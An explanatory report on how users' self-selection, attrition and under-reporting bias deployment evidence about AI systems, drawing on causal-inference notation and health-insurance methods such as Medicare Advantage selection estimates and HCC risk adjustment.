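# How users' own choices bias real-world evidence about AI safety and benefit

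## What a deployment record measures and how users' choices enter it

Deployment evidence is data on what happened while an AI system was in real use, as opposed to tests before release. It includes crash counts for automated cars, chatbot logs, insurance claims, user surveys and incident reports. Developers, regulators and buyers turn to such data because tests on fixed prompts leave out the people who will use the system. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes organisations that cannot judge whether a deployment will benefit them because they lack evidence on real outcomes. But users are self-selected, meaning that they decide for themselves whether, when and how much to use a system rather than being assigned to it. Those who choose to use it may have been more or less likely than others to come to harm even without it.

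Suppose two chatbots are equally safe, so that any given person runs the same risk with either. Their users come in two kinds. Low-risk users suffer 1 harm per 10,000 user-months (a user-month is one person using the product for one month) and high-risk users suffer 10. Product A has 90% low-risk users and product B has 60%. The harm rates per 10,000 user-months are then:

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

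B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6

A school system that moved all its pupils from B to A would prevent no harm, even though A looks 2.4 times safer in these figures. Collecting a hundred times as many user-months of data would only make the estimates of 1.9 and 4.6 more precise.

The user-months in this example are the exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, and the denominator of the rate. The split between low-risk and high-risk users is the case mix. Whatever makes a person high-risk is a confounder because it affects both which product people use and what happens to them. If each user's risk were recorded, an analyst could compare low-risk users with low-risk users (1 against 1) and high-risk with high-risk (10 against 10), and the apparent difference between the products would disappear. Usually risk is recorded only in part. Health insurers have the same problem and make do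 with risk scores that predict a person's costs from recorded traits.

### Splitting the difference between users and non-users

The same reasoning applies when the comparison is with people who do not use the system at all, and statisticians have a standard way to write it down. Let Y be the outcome, here the number of harms a person suffers in a month. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y₁ is what would happen to that person with the system, and Y₀ is what would happen without it. Only one of the two ever occurs. E[ ] stands for an average, and the words after the vertical bar name the group over which to take it, so E[Y₀ | user] is the average outcome that the actual users would have had if they had not used the system. Then:

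E[Y | user] − E[Y | non-user] = (E[Y₁ | user] − E[Y₀ | user]) + (E[Y₀ | user] − E[Y₀ | non-user])

The left side is the difference observed in the data. The first bracket on the right is the system's effect on the people who use it. The second is the difference that would have existed between the two groups without the system. The equation requires no assumption about how people behave. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) derives it in a few lines by writing the observed averages as potential outcomes, then adding and subtracting E[Y₀ | user].

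Suppose 90% of users and 60% of non-users are low-risk, and that without any chatbot, low-risk people suffer 1 harm per 10,000 person-months and high-risk people suffer 10. Suppose also that the chatbot adds 0.5 harms per 10,000 person-months among its users. Their rate would have been 1.9 without it, so it is 2.4 with it. The non-users' rate is 4.6. The observed difference is 2.4 − 4.6 = −2.2, which the equation splits into an effect of +0.5 and a pre-existing difference of −2.7. Users therefore come to harm about half as often as non-users, even though the chatbot increases their rate of harm.

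The analyst can read 2.4 and 4.6 from the data. The 1.9 cannot be observed, because those people did use the chatbot, and without that number the analyst cannot tell how much of the −2.2 is due to the chatbot. Corrections for self-selection are attempts to estimate the missing number, or to find a situation in which it equals something observable. Randomisation creates such a situation, because when a coin toss decides who gets the system, the two groups have the same average Y₀ and the second bracket is zero, apart from chance. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this is a much stronger guarantee than balance on recorded traits, and that without randomisation the bracket can be arbitrarily large.

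Selection can also account for the entire difference. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a contrived example in which marijuana has no effect on lifespan, yet smokers die younger because the people who choose to smoke it would have died younger anyway.

Researchers can occasionally observe something close to the second bracket by itself. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* cites Hungarian data from a period outside the epidemic, when the vaccine had little to protect against. Crude mortality was 5.3 per 100,000 person-days among the unvaccinated and 4.0 among the vaccinated, a gap of about a quarter that presumably reflects who got vaccinated. In a cohort of nearly seven million people, recipients of the mRNA vaccines had less than half the comparison group's risk of dying from causes other than COVID-19, even after statistical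 adjustment. The second bracket can therefore be large, and adjusting for recorded differences may not eliminate it.

### Where choice gets in

Users' choices enter a deployment record most obviously through adoption, because different chatbots attract different people. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers. ChatGPT use was more common among teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more (62%, against 52% below that income), while use of Character.ai, a service for talking with invented characters, was less common in the higher-income group (7%, against 14%). Income is not the same as risk, and the survey does not establish which service has the more vulnerable users, but a raw comparison of the two services' harm rates would compare different groups of teenagers.

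The bias from adoption can go either way. Careful or healthy people may be the first to take up a product, which makes it look better than it is, or people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, which makes it look worse. Insurers call these favourable and adverse selection. The best-known medical case is an example of favourable selection. *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials* (Ray, 2003) recounts that observational studies had consistently found 35–60% less coronary heart disease among women on hormone replacement therapy. Randomised trials then found no benefit, and one found an increased risk. Ray attributes much of the discrepancy to a "healthy user" effect, meaning that women who chose the therapy had healthier hearts to begin with.

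People who have adopted a system then choose what to use it for, and those choices affect its measured success rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses this problem in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In conversations on the Claude.ai website, success fell slowly as tasks got longer and, by extrapolation, would reach 50% at tasks taking a person about 19 hours. In traffic from developers' own software, it reached 50% at 3.5 hours. Anthropic suggests that the back-and-forth of a conversation may explain the slower decline, but warns that if users avoid tasks they expect the model to fail at, observed success overstates what it could do on the full range of tasks. Over time, users may also bring harder problems to a better model, which would keep the success rate flat even as the model improves.

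Users' choice of tasks can bias even a randomised trial. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, asked software developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described holding back any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI would save the most time, and METR concluded that its estimate of the time saved was probably too low. Anthropic's logs may have the opposite bias, because people may not bring AI the tasks it does badly.

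The results also depend on who is still around to be counted. Ray gives a hypothetical example in which, out of 100,000 women, 1,000 begin hormone therapy at the start of each of four years. In a woman's first year on the therapy, the rate of serious heart disease is 10 per 1,000 person-years, and afterwards it is 2. For comparable non-users it is always 4. The new users accumulate 10,000 person-years and 52 cases, a rate of 5.2, which is higher than the non-users' rate. Suppose the study also includes 10,000 women who started long before it began and have already come through their first year. They contribute 40,000 person-years and 80 cases. The combined rate for users is then 2.6, so the therapy appears to protect against heart disease.

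Something like this seems to have happened with the real data. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe a reanalysis of one of the hormone studies that compared women starting the therapy with women not starting it, instead of comparing current users with non-users. The reanalysis found an increased risk, similar to the trial's, where the original analysis had found a reduced one. That suggests the women who had started the therapy but were no longer among the current users may have mattered more than Ray's emphasis on healthy adopters would imply.

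AI companies' records of long-standing users have the same gap. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of the index that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks and about 4 with the full set of controls. Practice may well make people better at using Claude, but Anthropic also notes that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left, who are plausibly the ones it worked badly for. Attrition of this kind usually makes a product look better than it is. It can have the opposite effect when people leave because the product worked. If people leave a mental-health chatbot once they feel better, the remaining users will look worse than the group that started.

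Unlike users' other choices, the choice to report a harm changes only how many harms are recorded. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed doctors' feedback on AI scribes, which draft the notes of a medical visit. It cautions that a lack of feedback does not imply a lack of safety concerns, because a doctor may correct an error without reporting it. Under-reporting makes any system look safer than it is, and unequal reporting can distort a comparison in either direction. If product A's users report half of their harms and product B's users report a fifth, the true rates of 1.9 and 4.6 become reported rates of 0.95 and 0.92, and the two products look about equally safe.

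Providers also influence who uses a system. A provider may vet applicants, invite its most trusted customers first, or bar people it considers dangerous, which makes the system's early record better than it would be among the general public. It may instead deploy the system where problems are most common, which makes the record worse. The equivalent in drug research is called channelling bias, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* describes as prescribing certain treatments preferentially to certain kinds of patient.

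Institutions also choose when to adopt a tool, and places that adopt one to reduce detention tend to be trying to reduce it already. In 2017, New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial, and pretrial detention there has since fallen by 67%. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of the wider reform movements that accompany them.

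### Three neighbouring problems

A system's effect may differ from person to person. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety in real use depends on who is using a system and for what purpose, and this would hold even if a lottery had picked the users. For example, advice on fasting that is harmless to most readers can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. In the worked example, the average effect of 0.5 could combine 0.2 extra harms among low-risk users with 3.2 among high-risk ones (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.5). That average would be correct and unbiased for the present users, but the same chatbot would add an average of 1.4 harms if it were given to the non-users, 40% of whom are high-risk.

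Analysts may also have a sample that does not resemble the people they want to draw conclusions about. The term "selection bias" is used for both this problem and confounding. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses it for the second bracket of the equation, while *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) calls that confounding and keeps "selection bias" for distortions in who gets into the study. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, use the term for unrepresentative data. Their example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system whose developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems and which later drew criticism for performing poorly elsewhere. Either problem can occur without the other. A randomised trial among volunteers removes the second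 bracket but may still be a poor guide to people who would never volunteer. Comparing users of a product with non-users can still be confounded even if the data cover every user, which rules out a sampling problem among users.

Having a product can also change how people behave, which economists call moral hazard. If an inattentive driver buys a car that steers itself, that is selection, but if the driver becomes inattentive because the car steers itself, that is moral hazard, and the resulting crashes are part of the product's effect. Some of METR's developers said they attempted different kinds of task once they had AI agents. A log may not show whether a user changed or had always behaved that way.

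It therefore matters when researchers measure a confounder. Hormone therapy improves cholesterol levels, Ray notes, and women who choose it may have had better levels already. Adjusting for cholesterol measured after years of use removes part of the drug's effect along with the bias, but not adjusting may leave the bias in. Ray recommends recording such traits just before use begins. A chatbot company that sorts users into risk groups by what they write in their conversations has the same problem, because its chatbot may have influenced what they wrote.

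### When selection does not matter

Some questions can be answered without knowing Y₀. If a hospital wants to know how many people came to harm last month while using a chatbot, so that it can staff a clinic for them, it only needs to count them, whatever their reasons for using it. That count can also be used to forecast next month's cases, as long as the users and their habits stay roughly the same. In the opening example, B's users suffer 4.6 harms per 10,000 user-months, and someone ought to help them whatever the cause.

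Showing that a kind of failure occurs at all requires even less evidence. One well-documented case of an AI scribe recording a drug the patient never took would be enough. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* presents its findings as signals that safety issues exist in practice, not as measurements of the size of the risk.

Selection also doesn't bias a comparison when people's reasons for choosing are unrelated to the outcome. If people chose between A and B by the colour of the logo, the case mixes would match and comparing the raw rates would be fair. Reporting can cause bias even where selection doesn't. A plain count of harms needs no comparison group, but it includes only the harms that someone reported.

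## How health insurers detect that healthier or sicker people have joined

A health insurer's costs depend on who enrols as well as on what the insurer does. Suppose a plan has 600 members, half of whom cost $2,000 a year and half $8,000, and charges everyone the average of $5,000. If 100 of the cheaper members decide they are overpaying and leave, the average cost of the remaining 500 is $5,600, even though nobody has become sicker and the plan has changed nothing. The insurer has to raise its price or lose money. Insurers have had more reason than AI companies to find out who their customers are, because an AI company whose users are unusually vulnerable gets a worse safety record but rarely faces higher costs as a result.

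In *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen studied employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company, who could choose between more and less generous health plans. They detected adverse selection, the tendency of higher-risk people to join.

Favourable selection, which economists also call advantageous selection, is the reverse. Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008), in *Sources of Advantageous Selection*, found it in Medigap, private insurance for the part of a medical bill that patients must pay under Medicare, the US public programme for older people. People with Medigap had medical costs averaging about $4,000 less than those of people without it. But among people in similar health, those with Medigap had costs about $2,000 higher. Both can be true only if healthier people were more likely to buy the policies. Fang and colleagues traced this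 to buyers' income, education and cognitive ability, among other things, and found no sign that attitudes to risk explained it.

The extra $2,000 probably reflects moral hazard, because people see the doctor more often when someone else pays. In the raw comparison, the buyers' good health outweighed their extra visits.

### Do people with more cover have more accidents?

*Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Chiappori, 1999) reviews ways to test whether drivers know something about their own risk that their insurer doesn't. The best known is the positive correlation test, in which a researcher takes customers who look alike to the insurer and checks whether those with more cover have more accidents. The customers have to look alike because the test is meant to find differences in risk that the insurer's prices miss, which could hurt the insurer. An insurer that charges teenagers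 more has already accounted for their higher crash rate.

Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, applied the test to French drivers who had only recently got their licences. They used two equations:

A driver buys extra cover if Xβ + ε > 0

A driver has an accident if Xγ + η > 0

X is everything the insurer uses to set the price, such as the driver's age and type of car, and β and γ are the weights that fit the data best. ε and η are whatever X leaves unexplained. If they are positively correlated, then among drivers with the same X, those who buy more cover also tend to crash more. Chiappori and Salanié found no such correlation. Results from other car insurance data have been mixed.

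The accidents counted must be ones that drivers would report whatever insurance they have. A driver with only the legal minimum cover gains nothing by reporting a dent in their own door, so counting all claims would make better-insured drivers look riskier than they are.

Even with a perfect count, a positive correlation between cover and accidents could mean that worse drivers buy more insurance, that insurance makes drivers less careful (moral hazard), or both. Suppose 1,000 drivers look identical to the insurer. The half who buy extra cover have 10 accidents per 100 drivers in a year, and the other half have 6. The buyers may be worse drivers who would have had 10 with any policy. Or everyone might have had 6 without the extra cover, and the buyers became careless once someone else was paying for repairs. The gap of 4 is the sum of the pre-existing difference between the groups and the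 effect of the cover, and the data don't show how much comes from each. The buyers could even have been the safer drivers, with 2 fewer accidents per 100, if the cover then added 6.

A correlation of zero is no easier to interpret. Economists used to take it as evidence against adverse selection, because both adverse selection and moral hazard should push the correlation up. In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) showed that this inference can be wrong, using data on long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. Older people in a survey estimated their own chance of entering a nursing home. Their estimates predicted who later entered one, even after controlling for what an insurer would know, and people who gave higher estimates were more likely to have bought insurance. Yet the insured as a group were no more likely than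 the uninsured to enter a nursing home. Cautious people, such as those who always wore seat belts, were also more likely to buy the insurance but less likely to need it, which roughly offset the higher risk of the other buyers.

In *A Simple Test of Private Information in the Insurance Markets*, Gan, Huang and Mayer respond by statistically sorting people into types with different attitudes to risk and running the test within each type. This helps with the cancelling but doesn't separate selection from moral hazard.

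The equivalent test for a chatbot would be to check whether, among users who look alike to the provider (in age, country and subscription, for example), the heavier users come to more harm. The provider would need to know every user's outcomes. Insurers learn about outcomes because customers want their claims paid, but chatbot companies mostly don't. The result would also be harder to interpret than in insurance, because a driver chooses a policy before the year's accidents happen, whereas someone whose life is going badly may start using a chatbot more that same week.

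### Does average cost change when the price does?

Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen avoid the problem of moral hazard by comparing people who all have the same cover. The heads of Alcoa's business units set their employees' prices for health cover, so similar employees faced different prices for the same plans. When a higher price drives some people out of the generous plan, the researchers check whether the average cost of those who remain goes up or down.

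Suppose two sites each have 1,000 similar employees. At the first, the generous plan costs the employee $400 a year, 600 people choose it, and their medical costs average $5,000. At the second it costs $600, 500 people choose it, and their medical costs average $5,400. The 100 people who would join at $400 but not at $600 must then cost, on average:

(600 × $5,000 − 500 × $5,400) / 100 = $3,000

They cost less to insure than the people who would pay the higher price, so selection is adverse. If the average at the second site had been $4,600, the same calculation would give $7,000, and selection would be favourable. If the average had been $5,000 at both sites, the people who responded to the price would cost the same as the rest. Everyone in these averages has the generous plan, so any carelessness or extra doctor's visits it causes occur at both sites and can't explain the difference between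 them.

A cost curve plots average cost against the number of people enrolled. Einav and colleagues use its slope to determine whether there is selection and in which direction. At Alcoa they found adverse selection but estimated that it did little economic damage. The damage comes from employees who value the generous plan at more than it costs to insure them but go without it because sicker colleagues have pushed up the price.

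The method depends on prices being unrelated to health. If the business units with older workers had also charged less, the researcher would find higher costs at low prices and mistake the effect of age for favourable selection. Checking whether recorded traits such as age vary with price can catch the more obvious cases. The method also covers only people whose decision depends on the price, and employees who would never buy the generous plan could be very different from those who almost did.

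An AI company could run this test by offering its chatbot at randomly chosen prices and comparing the rate of harm among subscribers at each price, provided that it could record those harms and kept the model unchanged. Price might affect how much each subscriber uses the chatbot as well as who subscribes, so a difference in harm could come from either. If people who joined at the low price came to more harm, they might already have been at greater risk, or the chatbot might be worse for them in particular. An insurer has little need to separate these two explanations when setting a budget, but they have very different implications for a claim about safety.

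### What did people cost before they joined?

A more direct approach is to look at people before the product could have affected them. The largest current example comes from Medicare. Its members can stay in the traditional programme, where the government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. In 2025, 55% of those eligible were in private plans. The government pays these plans a fixed amount per member, based on what people in traditional Medicare cost in the same county and on the member's risk score, which reflects traits such as age and diagnoses. If members would have cost less than their scores predict, the government pays too much.

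The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that favourable selection will raise payments to private plans in 2026 by about 11%, or $57 billion, above what the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. Coding intensity, meaning that private plans record their members' diagnoses more thoroughly, adds another $22 billion, and other differences subtract about $3 billion, for a total excess of $76 billion.

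The simplest version of the method compares the costs of people who are about to switch plans with the costs of those who will stay. MedPAC looked at everyone who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan in 2023. After adjusting for county and risk score, it found that they had cost traditional Medicare 13% less in 2022 than the people who stayed. Future switchers cost less in every year from 2007 to 2022, by between 4% and 13%.

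For each person, MedPAC calculates what it calls a selection percentage:

S = y / (ȳ × r)

Here y is the person's actual spending, ȳ is the average in their county for someone with a risk score of 1, and r is the person's risk score. If the county average is $12,000 and a woman with a risk score of 1.5 costs $16,200, her predicted cost is $18,000 and S is 90%. She is financially attractive to a private plan because she costs less than predicted, even though she is sicker than average.

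The 11% estimate requires more than this, because MedPAC must estimate what S would be now for people who may have left traditional Medicare years ago. MedPAC starts with private-plan members who spent at least two full years in traditional Medicare before switching, because each year's risk score uses diagnoses from the year before. In 2023 there were about 8 million of them, or 26% of private-plan members other than those with kidney failure. MedPAC can observe S for these people in their last year before the switch.

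MedPAC then has to estimate how S has changed since. Someone who needed little medical care in one year will often need more later, because the good year was partly luck. This is called regression to the mean, and ignoring it would make the estimate of favourable selection too high. So MedPAC takes people who stayed in traditional Medicare throughout and sorts them into 110 groups by their value of S in the starting year, when they died (if they did) and whether they also qualified for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. MedPAC then adds the average change in the matching group to each switcher's starting value. If a switcher started at 92% and similar stayers moved from 92% to 96%, MedPAC puts the switcher at 96%.

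The remaining members have no usable record in traditional Medicare. MedPAC assigns them the average S of switchers who joined in the same year and match them on Medicaid status and timing of death. The calculation for a given year covers only people in private plans that year, so it also accounts for the fact that members who cost more than predicted tend to leave.

For 2023, S was 91%. If the payment system predicts that a member will cost $10,000, that member would actually have cost about $9,100, so the prediction is roughly 10% above the actual cost. The effect was 11% in 2022, and MedPAC averaged the two years to project the effect for 2026.

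The method doesn't show favourable selection in every group. Among patients on dialysis, the people who switched had cost 99% or 100% of what MedPAC would have expected based on those who stayed. The overall estimate changes by less than one percentage point when MedPAC matches people on additional traits such as race or prior spending. But the 2026 revisions to the method, which included correcting mistakes in how it handled people who had died, moved the estimates for 2016 to 2020 by two or three points, which is a lot for an effect of about ten.

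### The insurers' objections

Two insurance trade groups, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, call favourable selection an "unsubstantiated assumption" in *New Analysis Exposes Additional Flaws in MedPAC Report* (2025). The new analysis, which they paid for, is *Reviewing Methodological Issues in MedPAC's Analysis of Favorable Selection in Medicare Advantage* by Nighohossian, Chung and colleagues. It examines the version of the method that MedPAC used in 2024.

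One of its arguments is that people who plan to switch may put off treatment until they have the private plan, where it will cost them less. This would be a kind of moral hazard in advance, and it would make their last year in traditional Medicare look cheap. MedPAC's matching wouldn't correct for this, because people who intend to stay have no reason to wait. But Nighohossian and colleagues also note that in MedPAC's data the gap between future switchers and stayers shrank as the switch approached. If many people had been postponing treatment, the gap should have grown. Some postponement could still be hidden in a gap that was closing for other reasons, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap. MedPAC also cites evidence from deaths, which people can't postpone the way they can postpone treatment. Newhouse and colleagues (2019) found that people who chose a private plan as soon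 as they qualified for Medicare had 30% lower adjusted mortality in their first year than those who chose the traditional programme.

Another problem is that the gap might have kept shrinking after the switch. Nighohossian and colleagues argue that a single year's costs are a poor guide to later years. MedPAC uses the 110 groups for this reason, and has refined its method since the version those researchers criticised. In an earlier analysis, MedPAC used only stayers who later joined a private plan themselves, because they should resemble the switchers more closely, and found greater favourable selection. It still lists the change in S after joining among its main uncertainties, because nobody can observe what a private-plan member would have cost in traditional Medicare.

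The insurers have a stronger argument when they say that the method measures only a minority of members. The Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, complained in 2025 that the method leaves out 62% of members. By MedPAC's current figures, about three quarters have no direct measurement, and 35% have never been in traditional Medicare. If the unmeasured members differ from the switchers, the 11% figure could be far too high or too low.

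The available evidence suggests that people who join a private plan when they first qualify for Medicare are even more favourably selected than those who switch from traditional Medicare. Teigland and colleagues (2025) had records for about 11,000 people from before they turned 65 and joined a private plan. MedPAC calculated from those records that, after risk adjustment, they had cost 13% less than people who chose traditional Medicare. Data from Pelech and colleagues (2025) on people who had Medicaid before they qualified for Medicare give a gap of 23%. MedPAC's simple method puts the gap for switchers at 4% to 9% between 2015 and 2019. Another study, by the data company Inovalon and with AHIP's support, concluded the opposite, that private plans attract worse risks. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) dismisses it partly because its 10,287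 private-plan members were all recent retirees with continuous earlier insurance. That is a fair criticism, but the sample of Teigland and colleagues is also small and made up of people who had just turned 65. The two people who wrote the article also have a stake in the matter, because they co-wrote another study that Nighohossian and colleagues attack.

A plan can profit from medically complex members if they cost less than their risk scores predict. The woman with a risk score of 1.5 in the example above is one such member, and MedPAC has found favourable selection among people with high risk scores as well as low ones. The Healthcare Leadership Council also argues that private plans can't be attracting cheap members because their membership is increasingly diverse and medically complex, but this confuses being healthy with being cheaper than predicted.

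Finally, Nighohossian and colleagues object that MedPAC uses no data on what members cost once they are in private plans. Health Affairs Forefront replies that the plans' records of treatment are too incomplete to compare with traditional Medicare's. Better records still wouldn't show what MedPAC is trying to estimate, which is what those members would have cost without the plan. A private plan may require approval before treatment or limit the choice of doctor, so a member's costs there reflect the plan's management as well as the member's health.

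The bids that plans submit each year, which state what they expect to spend on standard Medicare benefits, provide a rough check. Without any correction for selection and coding intensity, the 2026 bids would imply that private plans can treat the same people for 28% less than traditional Medicare. With both corrections, the saving is 18%. Three recent studies estimate it at between 12% and 16%, and MedPAC thinks the studies may overstate it. Some large correction therefore seems necessary, although this check can't show how much of it should be for selection.

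For a mental-health chatbot, the matching test would compare future users' emergency visits in the year before they first opened it with those of people who never used it. This would require medical records from outside the company, each user's start date, and permission to link the two. The comparison would mislead if people turned to the chatbot because of a crisis, since their previous year would look worse than usual. The test would also be impossible for harms that only an AI system can cause, such as an AI scribe wrongly adding a drug to a patient's notes.

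## How risk adjustment works in health insurance and where it fails

Risk adjustment corrects for the risk that people carried before they joined a plan. Medicare does this by paying plans according to their members' risk scores. If the scores captured everything that matters, an insurer would have no reason to prefer healthy members. Researchers use much the same arithmetic to compare hospitals, but they adjust death rates instead of payments.

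### From medical bills to a payment

To build a score, an analyst needs people whose diagnoses and later costs are both on record. Medicare has this for members of its traditional programme, because the government pays their bills. The analyst runs a regression, which finds the dollar amounts that best fit this equation:

Cost next year = A + b₁D₁ + b₂D₂ + … + error

A is an amount for the person's age and sex. Each D stands for a group of diagnoses, and is 1 if a doctor recorded one of them this year and 0 if not. The coefficient b₁ is how much more people with D₁ cost, on average, than people who are the same on everything else in the equation. This may differ from the cost of the disease itself. If people with diabetes also tend to be frail and the equation doesn't include frailty, the diabetes coefficient will include some of the cost of frailty. That does no harm when the aim is to predict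 a budget.

Suppose the regression gives these amounts for Ruth, an invented 76-year-old with diabetes and heart failure:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Woman aged 75–79 | $4,800 |
| Diabetes with complications | $2,000 |
| Heart failure | $4,000 |
| Extra for having both | $1,200 |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 |

If the average member's predicted cost is $10,000, Ruth's risk score is 12,000 / 10,000 = 1.2. Her plan's base payment, the amount it receives for a member of average risk, depends on its bid and on local costs. If the base payment is $13,000, Medicare pays the plan 1.2 × $13,000 = $15,600 for the year. Dividing by the average, which MedPAC (2025) calls normalisation, lets Medicare apply one score to many different base payments.

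Ruth may cost $3,000, or $90,000 if she has a stroke. An insurer with thousands of members like her will roughly break even, as long as they resemble the people in the regression who had the same age, sex and diagnoses. Most of the failures below occur because the members differ from those people.

### The model Medicare uses

Medicare uses the Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) model. The *Report to Congress* (2024) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes how the model sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 categories, of which 115 affect payment. Related categories form a hierarchy in which only the most severe one counts, so a patient with both a heart attack and angina on record is credited only for the heart attack. The amounts for unrelated diseases are added together. Some pairs, such as diabetes and heart failure, carry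 an extra amount because they cost more together than the sum of their separate coefficients.

CMS has to decide which diagnoses to leave out of its risk adjustment model. Some conditions predict costs but doctors record them inconsistently, and paying for them would let a plan raise its income by recording them more often. Leaving them out makes the model harder to exploit but can also make it less accurate.

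CMS phased in the latest revision, V28, between 2024 and 2026. It fitted the model to spending in 2019 instead of 2015 and rebuilt the categories. The number of categories that affect payment rose from 86 to 115, but CMS removed 2,236 diagnosis codes from them and added 209, leaving 7,770. In *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) describe roughly 2,000 of the deleted codes as particularly open to strategic recording. CMS attributes only 75 of the deletions to a review aimed at discretionary coding, and the rest to general clinical updating.

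These models explain little of why one person costs more than another. The usual measure is R², the share of variation in individual spending that a model explains. Until 2000, Medicare adjusted payments only for demographic traits such as age and sex, which gave an R² of 0.8%. Adding the main diagnosis from hospital stays raised it to 5.5%, and the original HCC model of 2004, which also used diagnoses from doctors' visits, reached 9.8%. V28 has an R² between 11.6% and 18.9%, depending on the part of the Medicare population.

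A low R² is not a failure in itself, because much of next year's spending will come from falls, infections and new tumours that nobody can foresee, so insurers can't use it to select members. The problem is spending that patients or plans can foresee but the model doesn't predict. Some spending is foreseeable in this way. CAHPR (2025), a research centre at Brown University, reports that diagnosis-based models explained 5.1% of the variation in private-plan members' use of care, and that adding members' answers to health surveys raised this to as much as 6.0%.

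CMS prefers to judge the model on groups, using the predictive ratio:

Predictive ratio = total predicted cost of the group / total actual cost of the group

A ratio of 0.9 means that the model predicts 90 cents for every dollar the group costs. CMS found that both V28 and its predecessor predict somewhat too much for people with the highest predicted costs and too little for those with the lowest. Both models' predictions are accurate on average for people with seven or more chronic conditions and too high for people with fewer.

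CMS calculates these ratios for members of traditional Medicare, the same population it used to fit the model. This kind of regression almost automatically gets the average right for any group that has its own term in the equation. A ratio near 1 for heart failure is therefore weak evidence that the score is right for the heart-failure patients who join a private plan.

### Members who cost less than their scores predict

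Selection on traits that the score doesn't capture is called residual selection. MedPAC's 11% estimate of favourable selection measures exactly this.

Better risk adjustment can change whom insurers want to enroll without reducing what they gain. For example, say half of enrollees are healthy and half are sick. Healthy people cost $1,000 or $3,000 a year and sick people cost $10,000 or $30,000, with half of each group at each cost. If Medicare pays the overall average of $11,000 per person, a plan that attracts healthy people gains $9,000 on each, because they cost $2,000 on average. Medicare could instead pay each group's average cost, which is $2,000 for a healthy person and $20,000 for a sick one. A plan could then gain $10,000 per person by attracting the cheaper half of the sick, perhaps people whose heart disease is well controlled.

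Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, studied what happened after Medicare introduced the HCC model in 2004. They used a survey of Medicare members linked to their medical bills, which showed what people had cost in traditional Medicare before moving to a private plan. After the change, private plans enrolled people with higher risk scores, as Medicare had intended, but these new members cost less relative to their scores than earlier ones had. They found no evidence that overpayments fell overall.

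*Steps to Reduce Favorable Risk Selection in Medicare Advantage Largely Succeeded* (Newhouse, Price and colleagues, 2012) was more optimistic. It found that the gap in predicted spending between people who switched to private plans and people who stayed had narrowed markedly. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result, because predicted spending is the risk score, and plans that enrol people with high scores but low costs will also narrow the gap. It also found that differences in adjusted mortality had narrowed, which is harder to explain this way. Selection on health may have declined while selection on other things, such as how readily people go to a doctor, did not.

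Applicants have a legal right to join, but insurers can influence who enrolls without inspecting anyone, by choosing which specialists and drugs to cover. Some selection happens even when insurers don't intend it, since someone who rarely sees a doctor loses less from a limited choice of doctors.

### Scores that rise without anyone getting sicker

Suppose Ruth's plan searches her medical records and finds that she is also severely obese. Her risk score goes up, though her health hasn't changed. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, describes a similar case, a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. Adding severe obesity to his record raises the payment to his plan by nearly $2,000 a year, or 18%.

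Coding intensity is higher in private plans partly because of how they collect diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, doctors need only record the diagnoses that support the services they bill for. Private plans also send members health questionnaires and search their medical records for conditions that doctors left off the bill. KFF found that these searches, known as chart reviews, raised payments for one in six private-plan members. The extra diagnoses may be correct and still lead to overpayment, because the coefficients come from traditional Medicare. Obesity, for example, may be recorded there mostly for people in whom it causes serious problems, so its coefficient can be too high for someone whose obesity was found only by a chart review.

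A plan can have high risk scores because its members are sicker or because it records their illnesses more thoroughly, and the scores alone don't show which. Guan and Braverman (2022), in *Empirical Characteristics of Affordable Care Act Risk Transfer Payments*, found this problem in insurance for small employers, where insurers with low-scoring customers pay insurers with high-scoring ones. If customers' health differed between insurers only by chance, the payment per customer should shrink as insurers get larger, because chance differences average out. Between 2014 and 2017, at least 60% of the money transferred did not fit that pattern. Some insurers may have attracted sicker people and others may have recorded more illness, but the data could not separate the two explanations.

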